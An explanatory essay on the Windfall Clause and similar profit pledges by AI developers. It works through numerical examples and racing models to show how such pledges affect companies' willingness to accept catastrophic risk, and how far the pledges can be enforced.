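The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Under his version, an AI company's shareholders would keep its profits up to some very high level, perhaps $1 trillion a year, and humanity as a whole would receive the rest. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, developed this into a proposal for a binding contract. An AI developer would sign it with a "distributor", an organisation that spends the money on good causes. The amount due each year would depend on the developer's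 profits as a share of the world's total economic output. O'Keefe and colleagues gave these rates as an illustration:

| Slice of the company's yearly profits | Share of that slice it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Each rate applies only to profits within its slice, as in an income tax. A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would give away about 10% of them. If a company made $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when the world economy might produce $268 trillion, it would owe $488 billion. When the proposal appeared, the oil producer Saudi Aramco was the only company whose estimated profits exceeded 0.1% of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached 1%, the level at which they start to call profits a windfall.

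*The Windfall Clause* aims to share the gains from AI, not to prevent accidents. The money would support people who lost their jobs, reduce inequality and ease a turbulent transition. The paper addresses safety only indirectly, in its reply to the objection that smaller potential profits would discourage innovation. It says some discouragement might be acceptable when the public bears the harm that an innovation causes.

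Companies might sign because the promise is cheap and they could expect goodwill from customers, staff and governments in return. If a developer in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning that $5 trillion every year from 2060, the promise would have cost it $649m in present value at a 10% discount rate. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

### What a pledge does to the fast plan

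The fast plan would raise the example company's value from $10bn to $10.5bn, with a 1% chance of disaster. The next table shows what happens if the owners pledge part of any value above $10bn.

| Share pledged above $10bn | Owners' average gain from the fast plan | Highest chance of disaster they accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | $395m | 4.8% |
| 20% | $296m | 3.8% |
| 50% | $148m | 2.4% |
| 80% | −$1m | 1.0% |
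| 98% | −$90m | 0.1% |

Owners who pledge half, the highest rate in O'Keefe's illustration, still gain more from the fast plan. They switch to the careful plan only when they pledge about 80%, and their limit matches society's only at about 98%.

These figures also assume that the pledge starts at the value the careful plan would produce. If the owners pledged half of everything above $5bn instead, they would accept a 3.2% chance of disaster, because they would also have less to lose. A pledge that started above $10.5bn would have no effect.

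O'Keefe's thresholds are set as shares of world output, so they would line up with a particular company's profits only by chance. A company with profits equal to 2% of world output might consider a gamble that would either raise those profits by 5% or end them. Without a pledge, its owners would accept up to a 4.8% chance of ruin. Under the illustrative rates, they would accept up to 4.3%. If the company's profits were 10% of world output, putting it on the edge of the top bracket, they would accept up to 3.0% for the same gamble.

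The proposal avoids any sudden jump in the total amount due, because a jump would give a company a reason to hold its profits down. This design helps the Clause raise money but makes it a weak deterrent, because a pledge deters the fast plan only by making owners less eager for extra profit.

The distributor has the same financial interest as a charity that receives the profits above a return cap. If the owners pledged 80%, the distributor would get nothing from the careful plan and $396m on average from the fast one. O'Keefe and colleagues would give the distributor no vote in the company, which removes the most direct danger. They also list it as an advantage that governments might feel pressure not to interfere with a company whose success would benefit their citizens. This is a drawback for catastrophic risk, since it could discourage a government from stopping a dangerous project.

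### Pledges as taxes

In 1944 the economists Evsey Domar and Richard Musgrave showed that an income tax can lead investors to take more risk. An investor who stakes $40 on a bet with an even chance of gaining 50% or losing 40% will gain $20 or lose $16. If the government takes half of every gain and refunds half of every loss, doubling her stake to $80 gives her a gain of $40 or a loss of $32 before tax, and $20 or $16 after it. Her own possible gain and loss are the same as before, but the total at risk has doubled.

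The result reverses if the government taxes gains but refunds no part of losses. She then either gains $10 or loses $16 on her $40 stake, so she loses money on average and will probably refuse the bet.

A windfall pledge can resemble either tax. A company just below the threshold owes money only if its gamble succeeds, so the pledge discourages the gamble. Once profits are far above the threshold, a loss also reduces the donation, so the distributor in effect bears part of the loss. In the extreme case, a pledge of the same fraction of everything, like those of Anthropic's co-founders, makes owners no more cautious.

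### A race between developers

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by considering rivals. It starts from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which developers race to build a transformative AI system. Each developer has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it avoids disaster if it wins. The developer with the highest capability minus safety wins, so more caution slows a developer down.

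A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how much developers hate to lose. When e is 0, they don't mind losing, and when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over its closest rival. If the developers know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety is

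s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

If the leader's safety level is s and its lead is Δ, the rival would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ to overtake, and winning would then be worth just under s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)·s, where e is the level of enmity. The leader can raise its safety only until the two are equal, because beyond that point the rival would rather cut its safety and win. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

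Bova and colleagues then let every developer promise to donate a share τ of the prize if it wins. Donation enmity, e_wc, measures how developers feel about the causes that receive the money. At 0 a donated dollar is as good to the winner as one it keeps, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. The winner's safety becomes

s = Δ / (λe), up to a maximum of 1, where λ = (1 − τ) / (1 − τ·e_wc)

If developers see any value in the donations, λ is less than 1 and the pledge works like a reduction in enmity, because coming second is less bad when half of the winner's prize goes to something the loser cares about. The table uses the same lead and enmity as before, with a donation enmity of 0.2.

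| Share of the prize pledged | Winner's safety | Value to the leader | Value to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 56% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With a 50% pledge, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 10%, and both developers gain. The leader does best with a pledge of about 56%, the smallest that makes its victory completely safe. A larger pledge would cost it money without adding any safety.

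The leader would refuse such a deal if it disliked the chosen causes enough. In this example, no pledge would benefit the leader if donation enmity were above two thirds. Bova and colleagues find that developers generally tolerate less appealing causes when more competitors or other factors make the race more dangerous, because they then have more to gain from slowing it down.

### Limits of the racing model

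Pledging half works in the race and fails for the example company because the two have different reasons to take risks. In the racing model, the only drawback of safety is that it slows development, so a developer without rivals would choose perfect safety. The example company has no rivals but still picks the fast plan, because it earns more and outsiders bear most of the harm. The racing model leaves out that harm. Developers who pledge half accept a 10% chance of disaster, a hundred times what society would accept in the fast plan.

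The pledges in the model are also much larger than the ones O'Keefe proposed, because τ is a share of the whole prize. Under O'Keefe's proposal, a company earning 2% of world output would donate only about 10% of its profits, which in the model would raise the winner's safety from 0.50 to 0.54. Even a company earning all of world output would donate less than 47%.

Bova and colleagues assume that the pledges take effect only once every competitor has signed. This protects a company from being the only one to give its winnings away, but it also means that one refusal cancels the whole arrangement. The model's logic suggests this condition may be unnecessary. If only the leader pledged half, losing would still matter less to its rival, and the leader's safety would rise to 0.75. If only the rival pledged, the leader's safety would be 0.54.

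A company that signs alone may have trouble raising money, however. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that investors will prefer companies that have promised nothing, so the less public-spirited developers will win. If the leader's pledge cost it enough funding to cut its lead from 0.3 to 0.2, its safety would fall back to 0.5 and the benefit would disappear. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in shares and giving new investors a prior claim on the windfall. But a company could then shrink its promise by issuing more stock. If the pledge covered the first 100 shares and the company later sold 900 exempt ones, the pledge would cover only a tenth of the profits.

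The benefit also depends on whether developers trust the winner to honour its pledge. If they expected it to do so only half the time, a pledge to give away 50% would raise safety to 0.63 instead of 0.90.

The model's third assumption, that a disaster is equally bad for every developer, matters less. Bova and colleagues note that it would fit an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology. If a disaster instead ruined only the winner and left the loser with the same 0.4 it would get from a rival's safe victory, developers would be less desperate to win. The pledge would then have a smaller safety shortfall to correct, but it would still raise the leader's safety from 0.70 to 0.96.

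### Who could enforce the promise

Bova and colleagues argue that a pledge would be credible because developers would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead. In the example, the leader expects 0.81 with the 50% pledge and 0.50 without it, so it has good reason to stay in. But this argument covers only the period before the race ends. Once the leader has won safely, it gets 0.9 if it keeps the pledge and 1 if it breaks it.

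O'Keefe and colleagues anticipate several ways a company could escape a windfall commitment. It could book its profits in a subsidiary, so they would count the whole group's profits. It could pay out the money as dividends, but American law requires it to account for its debts first. It could sell its most valuable technology to a company that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit. They admit that a company this rich might also bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They propose choosing courts with a wide reach, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI system that would help the company in court.

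In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* (2020), the AI researcher doubts that any contract could withstand a company's efforts to escape it when so much money is at stake. A company that made $11 trillion in a year might rationally spend up to $10 trillion on getting out of the Clause, while the people who drafted it years earlier might have had a budget of $10m. Leike compares this with the "McLibel" case, in which two campaigners with about £30,000 lost to McDonald's, which reportedly spent several million. McDonald's outspent the campaigners by less than a thousand to one, whereas the company in Leike's example could outspend the drafters by a million to one.

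His figures fit Bostrom's version, in which the company gives away everything above $1 trillion. Under O'Keefe's rates and the 2060 forecast, the same company would owe about $1.7 trillion. Spending on lawyers also brings diminishing returns, but neither point removes the imbalance.

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English contract law, identifies a weakness that would exist even in an honest court. A developer close to a windfall would certainly have to pay if it honoured the contract, but might avoid paying if it broke it. Breaking the contract will often be cheaper.

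Damages for breaking the Clause may be tiny. English courts value a lost opportunity by its chance of occurring, and award nothing if they consider that chance "remote speculation". The low odds of a windfall therefore make the Clause cheap to break as well as to sign. In O'Keefe's example, a 1% chance of a windfall made the promise worth $649m. A developer that broke the contract early, before a court had good evidence that the odds had changed, might pay a sum of that order to escape donations of $488bn a year. Courts could value a breach much more easily after the profits arrived, but a developer planning to escape would have a strong incentive to act sooner.

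The other reason is that a court might refuse to order the developer to carry out its promise. English judges do not make such orders if the promise was given in return for nothing, if they think money is an adequate remedy, or if the order would force the developer to break a contract with someone who had acted in good faith. A developer could therefore sell its technology before the windfall to a buyer who did not know what it might become. O'Keefe's reply that the sale price counts as profit would help little if the price were far below the threshold.

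Better drafting could reduce these problems. The distributor could give something in return for the promise, and a panel of experts could set the damages, although the developer would want sceptics on the panel. The two sides could also state in the contract that a windfall is a realistic prospect, but a court might strike that out as a disguised penalty. A promise of shares looks easier to enforce, because English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique than to pay cash.

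Better drafting may not stop the recipient of a windfall commitment from giving up its claim, as happened at OpenAI. O'Keefe and colleagues mention OpenAI's original 100-fold cap as a variant of their proposal. Investors pressed for its removal, and without a court striking down the cap, the nonprofit entitled to the excess exchanged its claim for ordinary shares and a warrant. A distributor can give up its rights in the same way if it depends on the company or shares directors with it. The two attorneys general won concessions at OpenAI partly because they did not depend on it, so a windfall contract would be stronger if an independent official could also enforce it.

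### Pledges and proposals in 2026

No major AI developer is known to have signed the Windfall Clause in the form O'Keefe proposed. The closest equivalent is a plan Anthropic announced on October 18, 2026, shortly before publishing its prospectus. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company will commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve. Its board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. At the public offering's $1.5 trillion valuation, the first 5% would be worth $75bn.

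The announcement is unclear about the size of later steps. If each step requires a 50% rise over the previous one, a tenfold increase in value could take the fund's stake to 15%. If each step requires a rise of half the baseline value, the same increase could take it to 41%.

Between steps the fund owns a constant share, so the other shareholders would still accept up to a 4.8% chance of disaster under the fast plan. If a gamble would carry the company past the first step, success would cut their stake from 95% to 93%, so they would accept only a 2.7% chance of disaster for a 5% gain in the company's value. However, the board can decline to increase the fund's share, so investors have little reason to expect their stake to shrink.

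Enforcement looks weaker than in O'Keefe's design, because Anthropic will own the fund and no independent distributor will hold a contract. In *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026), experts say that the fund's legal form, a limited-liability company, gives its owner more control than a charitable foundation would and requires less disclosure. It also has no minimum level of spending. The accounting professor Brian Mittendorf sees the announcement as a statement of intent more than an immediate gift. Anthropic has promised details of the fund's governance in the coming months. Like O'Keefe, it presents the money as a way to share the gains, for example with workers displaced by AI.

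Pollard and Grantham-Philips report that in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a broader measure, a Public Wealth Fund that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people. In July, President Trump hinted at a public "contribution" from American AI companies but gave few details (Chow, 2026, *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*). If a public fund held ordinary shares, the other owners would be as willing to choose the fast plan as before.

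A progressive tax on very large profits could do more than a windfall clause. It would bind companies that refuse to sign, and governments have stronger means of collecting money than a charity does. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, concedes that taxation might be preferable overall. It favours a contract because a contract needs the consent of a few companies instead of a political majority, and because it could spread the money across borders.

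The second reason also matters for safety, because in a race between countries, a developer may see little benefit in revenue that a foreign government spends on its own citizens. If the developers in the racing example valued that revenue no more than a rival's victory, a 50% tax on the prize would raise the winner's safety only to 0.70, rather than 0.90.
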